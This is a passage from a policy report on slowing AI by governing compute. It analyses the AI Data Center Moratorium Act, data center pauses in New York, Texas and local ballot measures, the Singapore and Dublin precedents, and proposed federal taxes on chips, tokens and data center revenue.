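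The department may also have exceeded its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously advised that export rules didn't cover renting computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. They had also supported a bill to extend the law to remote access, apparently because they thought they needed it. The House has passed that bill, but it isn't law yet. Officials now say that the 2023 rule already prohibited many of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. If a court agreed with the critics, it could strike down the most original part of the new rule.

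China can still buy some good chips directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license but had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought this was because China was trying to build up its own chip industry.

### Who benefits from a license

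A common objection to licensing is that it protects companies that are already large. GeekWire noted that when Smith made his proposal, Microsoft had nearly 350 employees specializing in the governance of new technologies. A startup has to meet the same conditions with a handful of people. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a similar concern about OpenAI's proposal for mandatory audits and testing of new models. She compares these requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just before it joins the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

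The paperwork is probably a minor obstacle for data centers. A company that can spend $32 billion on a site like Abilene can afford a compliance department, and a startup that rents its chips wouldn't need a data center license of its own. It would have to rent from a licensed cloud company, though, and Microsoft is one of the largest. Smith's proposal would have given the big cloud companies some protection from cheaper, unlicensed competitors, even if he made it for good reasons.

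The problem gets worse when the government uses licenses to limit growth. If only a few new sites can open each year, a license becomes valuable, like a taxi medallion in a city that has stopped issuing them. Companies that already have data centers can charge more because few others can build. The Diffusion Rule's percentage limits also favored larger companies. A company with 2 million H100s could put 140,000 of them in one country outside the allied group, but a competitor with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. The government could auction the licenses, make them expire or reserve some for new companies. An auction would at least send the profits from scarcity to the public, although the richest companies would still win most of the licenses.

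### Licenses abroad but not at home

The Trump administration is willing to require licenses for chips in Malaysia but not for frontier AI in the United States. It has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models by executive order, and Khan notes that the June 2026 order relies on voluntary review instead. The Commerce Department also cannot apply its new chip rule to American data centers, because export law gives it power over chips that leave the country and what happens to them afterward. Licensing those data centers to slow AI would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

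## Stopping data center construction

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would go beyond licensing American data centers and stop their construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and spread its benefits. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). While the bill was in committee, New York, Texas and dozens of towns adopted narrower restrictions.

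### Which data centers the bill covers

Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data center if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", however little power it needs. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment for dense computing, meaning either at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware. The 20-kilowatt threshold separates Nvidia's racks from ordinary ones fairly well.

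On the earlier assumptions, 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 17 days. A builder could avoid the rack limit by putting a single air-cooled, eight-chip H100 server, which uses about 10 kilowatts, in each rack. But the site would still count if the owner trained large models there, so this would work only until someone discovered the training.

The bill doesn't define "at scale", so small AI companies can't be sure whether it covers them. It also covers some sites that have nothing to do with AI, such as a large cryptocurrency mine that cools its machines in tanks of liquid. It has no exemptions for universities, hospitals or the military.

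An owner couldn't avoid the limit by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings, because adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control count as one. A court might have to decide whether a fiber-optic cable makes two distant sites "otherwise connected".

### The ban on upgrades

The moratorium would apply to new construction, upgrades, and work already in progress, so a company halfway through building a $32 billion site like Abilene would have to stop.

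Without the ban on upgrades, the bill would be much weaker. Compute per watt has been rising by about 40% a year, so owners who kept replacing old chips could roughly double their computing capacity in two years without using more electricity. The bill doesn't specify when a repair becomes an upgrade. Replacing a broken H100 with another H100 is presumably a repair, while replacing a hall full of H100s with newer chips is presumably an upgrade.

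The Department of Energy could demand records, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The lack of fines may matter little for new buildings, because a large construction site is visible by satellite and banks are unlikely to finance an illegal one. Upgrades are easier to hide. Owners would have to report their energy use every quarter, but newer chips can do more computation on the same power, so an upgrade might not change the reported figures.

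If data center construction stopped, companies could still run their existing chips and move them from serving customers to research. The Sanders and Casar bill on superintelligence has the opposite gap, since it would let companies keep building data centers. If Congress passed both measures, companies would have far fewer new chips when training resumed.

### How the moratorium would end

The moratorium has no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require AI products to get federal approval before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. They would have to require the data centers to create union jobs and allow affected communities to reject them. One of these laws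 would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

A ban on subsidies is easy to write, but no law can guarantee that AI won't displace anyone. Still, a later Congress could ignore the conditions for lifting the moratorium and repeal it in one sentence, because one Congress can't bind the next. The conditions are therefore mainly a list of what the industry would have to concede to win supporters' votes.

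Those votes would matter because, if the moratorium passed, 41 senators could use the filibuster to keep construction illegal, just as 41 can now use it to keep construction legal.

### The ban on exporting chips

The bill would also make the Commerce Department block exports of hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover computers, networking equipment and storage as well as chips. Unlike the export rules discussed under licensing, it would apply equally to Japan and China. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would stop a global race to replace workers or build an AI that destroys the planet.

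Probably no country would qualify at first, since even the EU doesn't make developers wait for approval before they release a model. American data centers couldn't install new chips either, because of the ban on upgrades. Nvidia would then sell AI chips mostly for repairs and small systems.

The bill could therefore come close to freezing the world's stock of American AI chips. Global AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, and at that rate a complete one-year freeze would leave the world with about 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 52 million. The actual effect would be smaller because Chinese factories would keep making chips. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. To restrict those chips, the US government would have to rely on its claim to control foreign goods made with American technology.

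### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on new data centers on July 14, 2026. Maine's legislature had passed one in April, but the state's governor vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that Hochul's order delays construction for up to one year.

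Although called a moratorium, the order only pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while officials study the effects on electricity, water, air and noise. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that developers whose applications the state had already declared complete can continue, and that towns can still issue their own permits. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, as is Empire AI, the state's computing consortium.

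A company could still build a 49-megawatt site. That is enough for about 34,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a week.

State legislators had passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would exempt projects already under construction and add rules on renewable energy and labor for sites as small as 5 megawatts. Dalban (2026) reported in early December that the bill was on its way to Hochul, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. She has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

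### Texas

Texas has the fastest-growing data center market in the country. On August 3, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators not to connect any more data centers to the state's main grid until they had audited every project waiting for a connection. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their financing, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

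The pause applies to facilities of any size, including cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage as well as AI. But National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it may not apply in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to sites that generate all their own power. Developers in a hurry therefore have a reason to install gas turbines, which could worsen local air pollution.

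The grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The audit might even help serious developers, because regulators could study their projects sooner if speculative ones dropped out. More than 1,800 projects are waiting for connections (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

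### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored restrictions in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. News outlets gave totals between 41 and 45, partly because some counted before all the results were in.

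About half of the ballot measures were in Ohio. Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, with more than three-quarters of the vote in each. Many other towns set a limit of 25 megawatts, and some measures last only 180 days. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). State laws often protect projects that already have approval.

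| Measure | Size limit | What it stops | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act (proposed) | None for large-scale AI, otherwise 20 MW | Construction and upgrades nationwide | Chips already installed |
| New York order, July 2026 | 50 MW | Some state permits, for up to a year | Completed applications, exempt uses |
| Texas pause, August 2026 | None | New connections to the main grid | Other grids, self-powered sites |
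| Local measures, November 2026 | Often 25 MW | New sites in one community | The next town, approved projects |

More states may follow. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has pledged to pause new large projects on her first day in office, and legislators there are discussing an 18-month moratorium, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign.

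### Electricity bills or AI risk

The politicians who imposed these pauses weren't trying to slow AI. Hochul talked about electricity bills, water and noise. Abbott wrote that he wanted affordable power and a reliable grid, and in the same letter he praised American leadership in technology. Jamil Davis, an organizer who knocked on doors in Florida, told Mother Jones in *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

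Sanders does want to slow AI. His office said in March that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", and the bill's findings are mostly warnings about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction. Only one, about a huge Meta site in Louisiana, deals with a data center's electricity use.

Some of his allies emphasize other concerns. *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), from the office of Rep. André Carson, starts with the cost of groceries, gas and housing. The March press release listed "the future of humanity" among the things unsafe AI threatens, but Ocasio-Cortez's June release replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The Senate text has the original wording.

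Polls don't show clearly how many voters share Sanders's aim. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. A Gallup poll in March found that 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, though many of them might not mind one in another state.

What counts as success depends on the motive for opposing construction. Suppose a developer cancels a 500-megawatt site in New York and builds it in Pennsylvania. The move satisfies New Yorkers who worried about noise and water, but it gives people worried about superintelligence a delay of a few months at most. If the developer instead stays, builds its own clean power supply and recycles its water, most local complaints disappear and AI development continues as planned.

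People who support a moratorium for different reasons may disagree about when to end it. Micaela Lara Cadena, a New Mexico legislator who proposed a moratorium in July, told KRWG that some of its new supporters had helped bring Project Jupiter to the state, a 1,400-acre campus that will provide AI infrastructure for Oracle and OpenAI. She worries that these supporters will weaken the rules that follow. People who want to slow AI have even more reason to worry, because good rules on water and electricity bills could satisfy most of the coalition, which might then agree to end the moratorium.

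### How much capacity the pauses delay

Nobody has a good count of the computing capacity these measures have delayed. The largest estimates come from lists of companies' requests for electricity, and many of those requests will never become data centers.

In Texas, large users have requested 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts. Data centers account for about 90% of the requests. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, their share would power about 290 million H100s, nearly 15 times the world's AI computing capacity. But the requests are a poor forecast of what will be built, because a developer can request power at several places for one project or ask before it has financing.

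BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, made a more selective estimate. It found that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Even that much power would be enough for 34 million H100s, more than the world has now, so most of the capacity can't have been about to open. A four-month audit may barely delay a site due to connect in 2029, but it delays a site that was ready to connect when the pause began by the full four months.

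The New York order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests, two-thirds of which arrived in 2025. But according to Reason, the Pew Research Center counted only six planned data centers in the state in February. WXXI News names one project that the order would probably delay, a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County. That is only about 4% of 12 gigawatts, but the site could hold about 345,000 H100s, nearly a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

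The local votes have probably had even less effect so far. *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, an article in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams, reports that a 25-megawatt limit blocked a $2 billion Amazon site in Sunbury, Ohio. Amazon had planned to begin construction in 2028, so the vote hasn't delayed any chips yet.

Delaying a data center also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of working chips. Factories keep making them, and a buyer whose site in Texas isn't ready can install them elsewhere or sell them to someone with space. If chips are the bottleneck, a local pause mostly changes where they are installed. A pause reduces the world's working capacity only if suitable buildings and power are scarce everywhere. Microsoft's late deliveries this year suggest that they sometimes are.

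### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity and land was scarce. It lifted the moratorium in January 2022 but kept rationing capacity. In 2023 it gave four applicants permission for about 80 megawatts in total.

Developers went to the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait from Singapore, where land and power are cheaper. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021. Three years later it had well over 1,000, counting sites that companies were still planning or building.

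Singapore's moratorium clearly contributed to Johor's data center growth, but it wasn't the only cause. Most of the growth came after Singapore lifted the ban, during the global AI boom, and some came from Chinese companies renting American chips they couldn't buy. Singapore's continued rationing probably mattered more than the three-year ban.

The policy was fairly successful for Singapore. It saved land and electricity, and Singaporean companies could still use computers a few dozen kilometers away. It would have failed as a way to slow AI, because the region ended up with far more computing capacity than before. Johor has since become more selective about data centers that use a lot of water, so developers may eventually have to move again.

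### Dublin

Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in 2022 and didn't expect to connect more there until about 2028. Unlike Singapore's government, it was mainly concerned that the local grid would run out of power.

Data centers still grew from 14% of Ireland's metered electricity use in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already had contracts could add more servers under them. Some developers tried to do without a grid connection by connecting to the gas network and generating their own electricity. In late 2025, Ireland's energy regulator again allowed data centers to connect to the grid if they provide enough generation or storage of their own.

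The same could happen in Texas, where sites with an approved connection, such as Abilene, can fill up while new sites wait for one. Self-powered sites may not have to wait. A total ban on upgrades, like the one in the Moratorium Act, would have prevented much of Dublin's growth.

### Why training sites move more easily

A site that only trains models exchanges little urgent information with the outside world. The text used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 62 terabytes, at four bytes per token. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 14 hours, and the developer has to send it only once. The finished model is about 810 gigabytes, which takes 11 minutes to send back.

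A data center that serves users has to respond quickly. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal from New York to Ohio and back takes at least 8 milliseconds. A round trip between Virginia and Malaysia, about 15,500 kilometers apart, takes at least 155 milliseconds. That delay is hardly noticeable when a chatbot spends ten seconds writing an answer, but it is a nuisance in a voice conversation. An agent in Malaysia that checked a database in Virginia 100 times in sequence would spend more than 15 seconds waiting. Many banks, hospitals and government agencies must also keep their data in their own country.

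A local moratorium is likely to drive away training sites first, even though people who want to slow AI care about those sites most. The sites that stay will tend to serve nearby customers.

But moving a training site abroad is difficult, because few places can spare the hundreds of megawatts it needs. The developer also has to trust a foreign government not to seize the chips or steal the model. A company that gives up a half-finished American site may lose a year or two by starting again in the Gulf, so even an imperfect national moratorium would cause some delay. The export ban is meant to prevent such moves by denying the new site its chips.

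### Opponents and supporters

Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, which represents Google, Meta and others, said that even a twelve-month pause would push investment out of New York. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said it would kill good union jobs. Both have an obvious interest in opposing the pause, but the evidence from Johor supports Samuels. Hochul could reply that a year's delay is reasonable if it leads to better rules, particularly if the investment would have raised everyone's electricity bills. Reason considers the fears about energy and water disproven, and expects the year to produce convoluted regulations.

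A moratorium also helps companies that already have data centers. National Law Review notes that existing sites will face less new competition and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Under the Moratorium Act, SpaceXAI would keep Colossus 2, while a new rival couldn't build anything similar. Scarce licenses create the same problem, but a moratorium makes it worse because nobody could buy a way in.

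Others object that the bill is poorly targeted. Most AI chips don't train frontier models, so a construction ban would mostly affect people who use AI for ordinary work. It might not even reduce frontier research very much. A company with a fixed number of chips and growing demand from customers might cut research to protect its revenue, or it might turn customers away to stay ahead of its competitors.

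A more serious objection is that a construction ban would use up the American lead over China, which IFP wants to lengthen by building more data centers at home. If the capacity of Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, about 12% of Colossus 2's, doubled every seven months, as the world record has, it would match Colossus 2's current capacity in about 22 months.

Sanders's answer is the export ban, which would withhold American hardware from any country that didn't adopt similar safeguards. His office also points out that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would favor slowing down if others did too.

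The threat would probably work better on allies than on China. Japan and Germany depend on American chips and might change their laws to keep buying them. China already can't buy the best American chips and is building up its own industry, so it has less to lose by refusing. Chinese companies would lose some of the chips they still buy legally or rent in Southeast Asia. That would slow them down, and they might not be able to double their capacity every seven months. A pause of about a year could therefore be fairly safe for the American lead. But the moratorium has no end date, and 41 senators could keep it going for much longer.

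The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* said in June that its chances were poor because the administration wants faster construction, and both versions will expire on January 3, 2027, if they don't pass. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium and could lead the committee in the next Congress, but Trump could still veto a moratorium. For now, states and towns decide whether to allow data centers, but they can't stop the chips from going elsewhere.

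## Taxing computing capacity

Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and in June 2026 its legislature decided to tax them instead of stopping them. A tax makes chips or electricity more expensive but lets companies decide how much to buy. How much it slows AI depends on how much less companies buy when the price rises. Nearly all the taxes that American politicians have proposed so far are meant to raise money.

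### Virginia's electricity tax

Data center operators in Virginia pay 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) adds that the tax also covers qualifying power that operators generate themselves, so installing gas turbines is no easy way out. For an H100 that runs all year at 1.45 kilowatts, the tax is

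1.45 × 8,760 hours × $0.011 ≈ $140

Renting the same chip at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so the tax adds 0.8%. Few companies would cancel a data center over such a small increase. The state also refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year, so the industry's total tax stops growing once data centers draw an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Partly because of this refund, Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* concludes that the state wanted to balance its budget, not to discourage data centers.

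The electricity tax was a compromise. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and the exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports that state senators had proposed ending the exemption in 2027. Ending it would have affected chip purchases much more than the electricity tax, because a 6% sales tax on a $31,000 H100 would be about $1,900, as much as 13 years of the electricity tax.

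The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* opposes such exemptions everywhere, mainly because they take money from schools and other public services. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

### Proposals in Washington

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate |
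|---|---|---|
| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tokens or AI sales, whichever yields more | 2% of token value or 3% of sales, rising with unemployment |
| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | Data centers' total revenue | "Low single-digit" percentage |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan | Energy used by data centers | Not specified, but larger sites would pay more |
| Investor Mark Cuban's plan | Tokens | Under 50 cents per million |

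Casar's bill would spend the money on public jobs in areas like housing and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The rates come from a bill tracker's summary, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which also describes exemptions for some research and nonprofit uses.

Wyden wants to help workers and communities too. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which sets out his plan, says it "will not end data center development". Warren presents her tax as a way for families to share in the gains from AI, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people’*.

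Cuban also wants to push large model operators toward efficiency, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. His tax is small per token but could be the highest of the four. A chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million an hour, so a tax of 50 cents per million would come to $1.80 an hour, nearly as much as it costs to rent the chip. For a model that sells at $25 per million tokens, the same tax would add only 2% to the price.

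Wyden would also stop owners of new data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Senator Mark Warner would do the same for AI data centers, except those with a high environmental rating, according to the Tax Foundation. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting a $1 billion chip order saves a profitable company $210 million in tax, whether it deducts the full amount at once or over several years. Spreading the deduction over the usual five-year schedule would delay part of that saving, costing the company about $26 million at 8% interest and making the chips less than 3% more expensive.

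Sanders has proposed a much larger tax that doesn't depend on how many chips a company uses. AI companies would have to give the government half of their stock, which would pay dividends to every American, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The government could use its votes on company boards to slow development.

### Raising money or slowing AI

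A tax that sharply reduces AI use probably won't raise much money, because it leaves little to tax. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that every tax aimed specifically at AI faces this conflict between reducing use and raising money. They would rather tax income from capital in general, since much of the gain from AI will probably go to investors.

Most economists who write about taxing AI are also thinking about revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that governments depend heavily on taxing wages, which could shrink if AI replaces workers. It recommends taxing consumption instead, including AI services. A tax on tokens fits this approach well if businesses are exempt, but a tax on chips doesn't, because chips are equipment used to produce other things, and taxing equipment makes the whole economy less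 productive.

Korinek and Lockwood would make chips a main target of taxation only in a later stage, when AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on such systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Four percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 800,000, while the stock grew by about 12 million over the past year, so even this tax would hardly slow growth at today's pace. But Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to change behavior, including those meant to reduce existential risk, so their paper isn't an argument against such taxes.

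Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", according to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Johnson is concerned about jobs, and protecting them could require a different tax from one aimed at dangerous models. TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) describes a proposal to tax AI use when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. This is sensible insurance for workers, but if AI raised real wages while becoming harder to control, the government would be paying companies to speed up.

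*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) rejects slowing AI even to protect jobs. Ostertag expects productivity growth to create work and wants the government to spend more on retraining and unemployment insurance. Her argument is about automation in general, though, and doesn't settle whether a few companies are building frontier models too quickly.

### What a 25% tax would do

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. If it is constant, a 25% tax that buyers pay in full multiplies purchases by 1.25 raised to the power of the elasticity. There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of the elasticity for frontier AI companies, so the table uses two plausible values. The delay calculation assumes that computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

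| Elasticity | Cut in purchases from a 25% tax | Delay in capacity | Tax needed for a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 2.8 months | 25% |
| −0.3 | 6.5% | Less than a month | 110% |

An elasticity of −1 describes a company that spends all the money it can raise, because $1 billion buys 20% less when prices are 25% higher. An elasticity of −0.3 might describe a company that needs a certain number of chips to keep up and can raise more money to pay for them.

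Better chips would also weaken the tax's effect. If they provide 40% more computing per dollar each year, about the same as the recent gain per watt, the price of computing would fall back to its pre-tax level in eight months. Companies would then buy at least as much computing as they did before the tax, though still less than they would have without it. To keep the price where the tax first put it, the government would have to raise the rate from 25% to 75% after one year and 145% after two.

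The tax might not raise the price of chips at first. When factories can't meet demand, Nvidia already charges about as much as buyers will pay. It might then have to absorb most of the tax, and would sell just as many chips. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing such excess profits an efficient way to raise money, but the tax wouldn't slow AI development until lower profits discouraged companies from expanding chip production.

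### When rivals pay the same tax

A company that fears falling behind may pay almost any tax if its competitors don't have to. But an extra chip's value to a company depends largely on how many chips its rivals have, so a tax on all the companies may still change what they do.

Economists often study such races with a simple model by Gordon Tullock. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the chips. Each company does best by spending $25 billion on chips. With a 25% tax on chips, each still spends $25 billion, but $5 billion of that is tax, so it buys 20% fewer chips. Each still has a 50% chance of winning and is no worse off, because the tax takes money the companies would have spent trying to cancel out each other's purchases.

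If only one company pays the tax, it buys 21% fewer chips and its chance of winning falls to 44%, while its rival buys 1% fewer chips. American companies could therefore accept a tax on all of them much more easily than one that spared a serious competitor in China.

The model leaves out a lot. If the winner is the first company to complete a training run of a certain size, both companies may pay whatever that costs, including the tax. The same tax also affects companies differently, because Google can pay it from advertising profits, while a startup may have to give up. A 25% tax on the roughly $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.5 billion, or 9% of its revenue. That's a significant expense, but Anthropic's unspent funding would cover it many times over.

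### A tax or a cap

The government could instead limit the number of chips directly. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares a tax with a cap when the government doesn't know what a reduction will cost. A cap fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax fixes the cost of each additional unit and leaves the quantity uncertain. In the table, a 25% tax cuts purchases by 6.5% to 20%. A cap that guaranteed a 20% cut could raise the price by 25% to 110%.

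Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm grows compared with the cost of preventing it. In Weitzman's simplest case, the advantage of a tax is

σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost, c is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and b is how steeply the benefit of each further cut falls. A tax is better if c is larger than b, because a cap that is slightly too strict would be very expensive. A cap is better if b is larger, because slightly too many chips would do a lot of damage.

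A tax suits harms that grow gradually with the number of chips, such as higher electricity bills and lost jobs, while a cap suits the danger from superintelligence, which might appear suddenly once someone has enough compute. But nobody knows how much compute is enough. If the danger could begin anywhere from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, each additional chip slightly raises the chance of disaster, so the expected harm rises more smoothly than the actual harm would. Weitzman's argument therefore supports a cap less strongly than it first seems to.

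The speed of the buildout favors a cap over a tax. A year's carbon emissions change the total in the atmosphere only slightly, so a government that sets a carbon tax too low has time to correct it. When computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, over 60% of it is less than a year old, so one year with too low a tax adds many chips that will work for years. Anyone who thinks that frontier AI is close to causing an irreversible catastrophe should therefore prefer a cap. For the other harms, a tax is probably better. Under either policy, AI capability would keep rising as methods improved.

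*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a limit on chip production, which would cap the compute available for AI progress. The limit would also raise prices for everyone, including people who can barely afford compute now. As with scarce licenses, private companies would keep the extra profit unless the government held an auction, whereas a tax would automatically raise money for the government.

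### Taxing training more than inference

Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting AI development from compute taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want to tax only tokens that final consumers use, partly to avoid discouraging innovation. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI has reason to tax development instead, because a tax on training and experiments makes the next model more expensive while people can keep using existing ones at the old price.

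A token tax could even lead an AI company to shift chips to research, by making it less profitable to serve customers. But over time the company would have less revenue to spend on chips, so the overall effect on research is uncertain.

Taxing training has weaknesses too. According to Gordon and Patel, the amount of taxable computing shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Tax officials would also have to tell training from inference, and companies would have a financial reason to blur the difference. Tokens are easier to find on a bill, but one model can split the same sentence into more tokens than another. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the count, apply an average rate if that failed, and inspect the model's internal records as a last resort. Casar's bill partly avoids the problem by taxing the tokens' market value.

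### Chips bought abroad or made in-house

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists both a tariff on chips and an export fee. An American tariff would make chips more expensive in Texas than in Malaysia, so some projects would relocate. An export fee would have the opposite effect. A government that wanted fewer chips everywhere would need something like both.

A border adjustment taxes imports as if they were made at home. This is simple for tokens because the government can tax an American customer's purchase wherever the data center is, as Irwin and colleagues propose. A training run abroad is harder to tax because only the finished model enters the country. The developer would have to report how much compute it used worldwide and pay the tax before selling the model in the United States, much as European importers of steel have to account for the carbon emitted in making it. This would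 work on companies that need American customers, but not on a foreign government that wants the model for itself.

Wyden's plan covers data centers in space but leaves foreign ones for later. It deals more carefully with companies that use their own data centers. Google doesn't bill itself for running its own model on its own chips, so there is no revenue to tax. The plan would therefore tax the largest operators on at least a minimum amount of revenue, which officials would calculate from the data center's costs plus a normal profit.

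A tax on tokens would miss people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware, because they don't buy tokens. Casar's bill would tax a company that does this only if it uses the model to cut labor costs. A tax on chip sales has a similar gap, because Google designs its own AI chips and doesn't sell them to itself at a market price. The government could tax performance instead, using the TPP unit from the Diffusion Rule. A 25% tax on a $31,000 H100 works out to about 49 cents per TPP, and at that rate a company would owe the same amount on an in-house chip with the same performance.

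### Fifty-one votes

A tax has a political advantage over a moratorium or a training ban. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A chip cap almost certainly couldn't pass this way, because reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The incoming Democratic majorities could pass an AI tax without any Republican votes, though Trump could still veto it.

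Opponents already have a good argument against taxing revenue. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax*, warns that Wyden's plan could push data centers' tax rates above 100%. If an operator keeps 2.5 cents of each dollar as profit, a 3% tax on revenue is more than its entire profit. The operator could pass some of the cost on to customers, but a company with thin margins might close while Google stayed open. A tax on each chip's performance would also hurt companies with low profits, but it would at least charge every company the same for the same computing capacity.

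## Limiting the credit that pays for data centers

A credit limit makes it harder to raise the money to buy chips, whereas a tax raises their price. Financial regulators already restrict risky lending, so they could restrict lending for data centers without waiting for Congress to create a new department. But their job is to protect the financial system, and they warned about AI debt throughout 2026 because they feared a crash, not because they wanted to slow AI.

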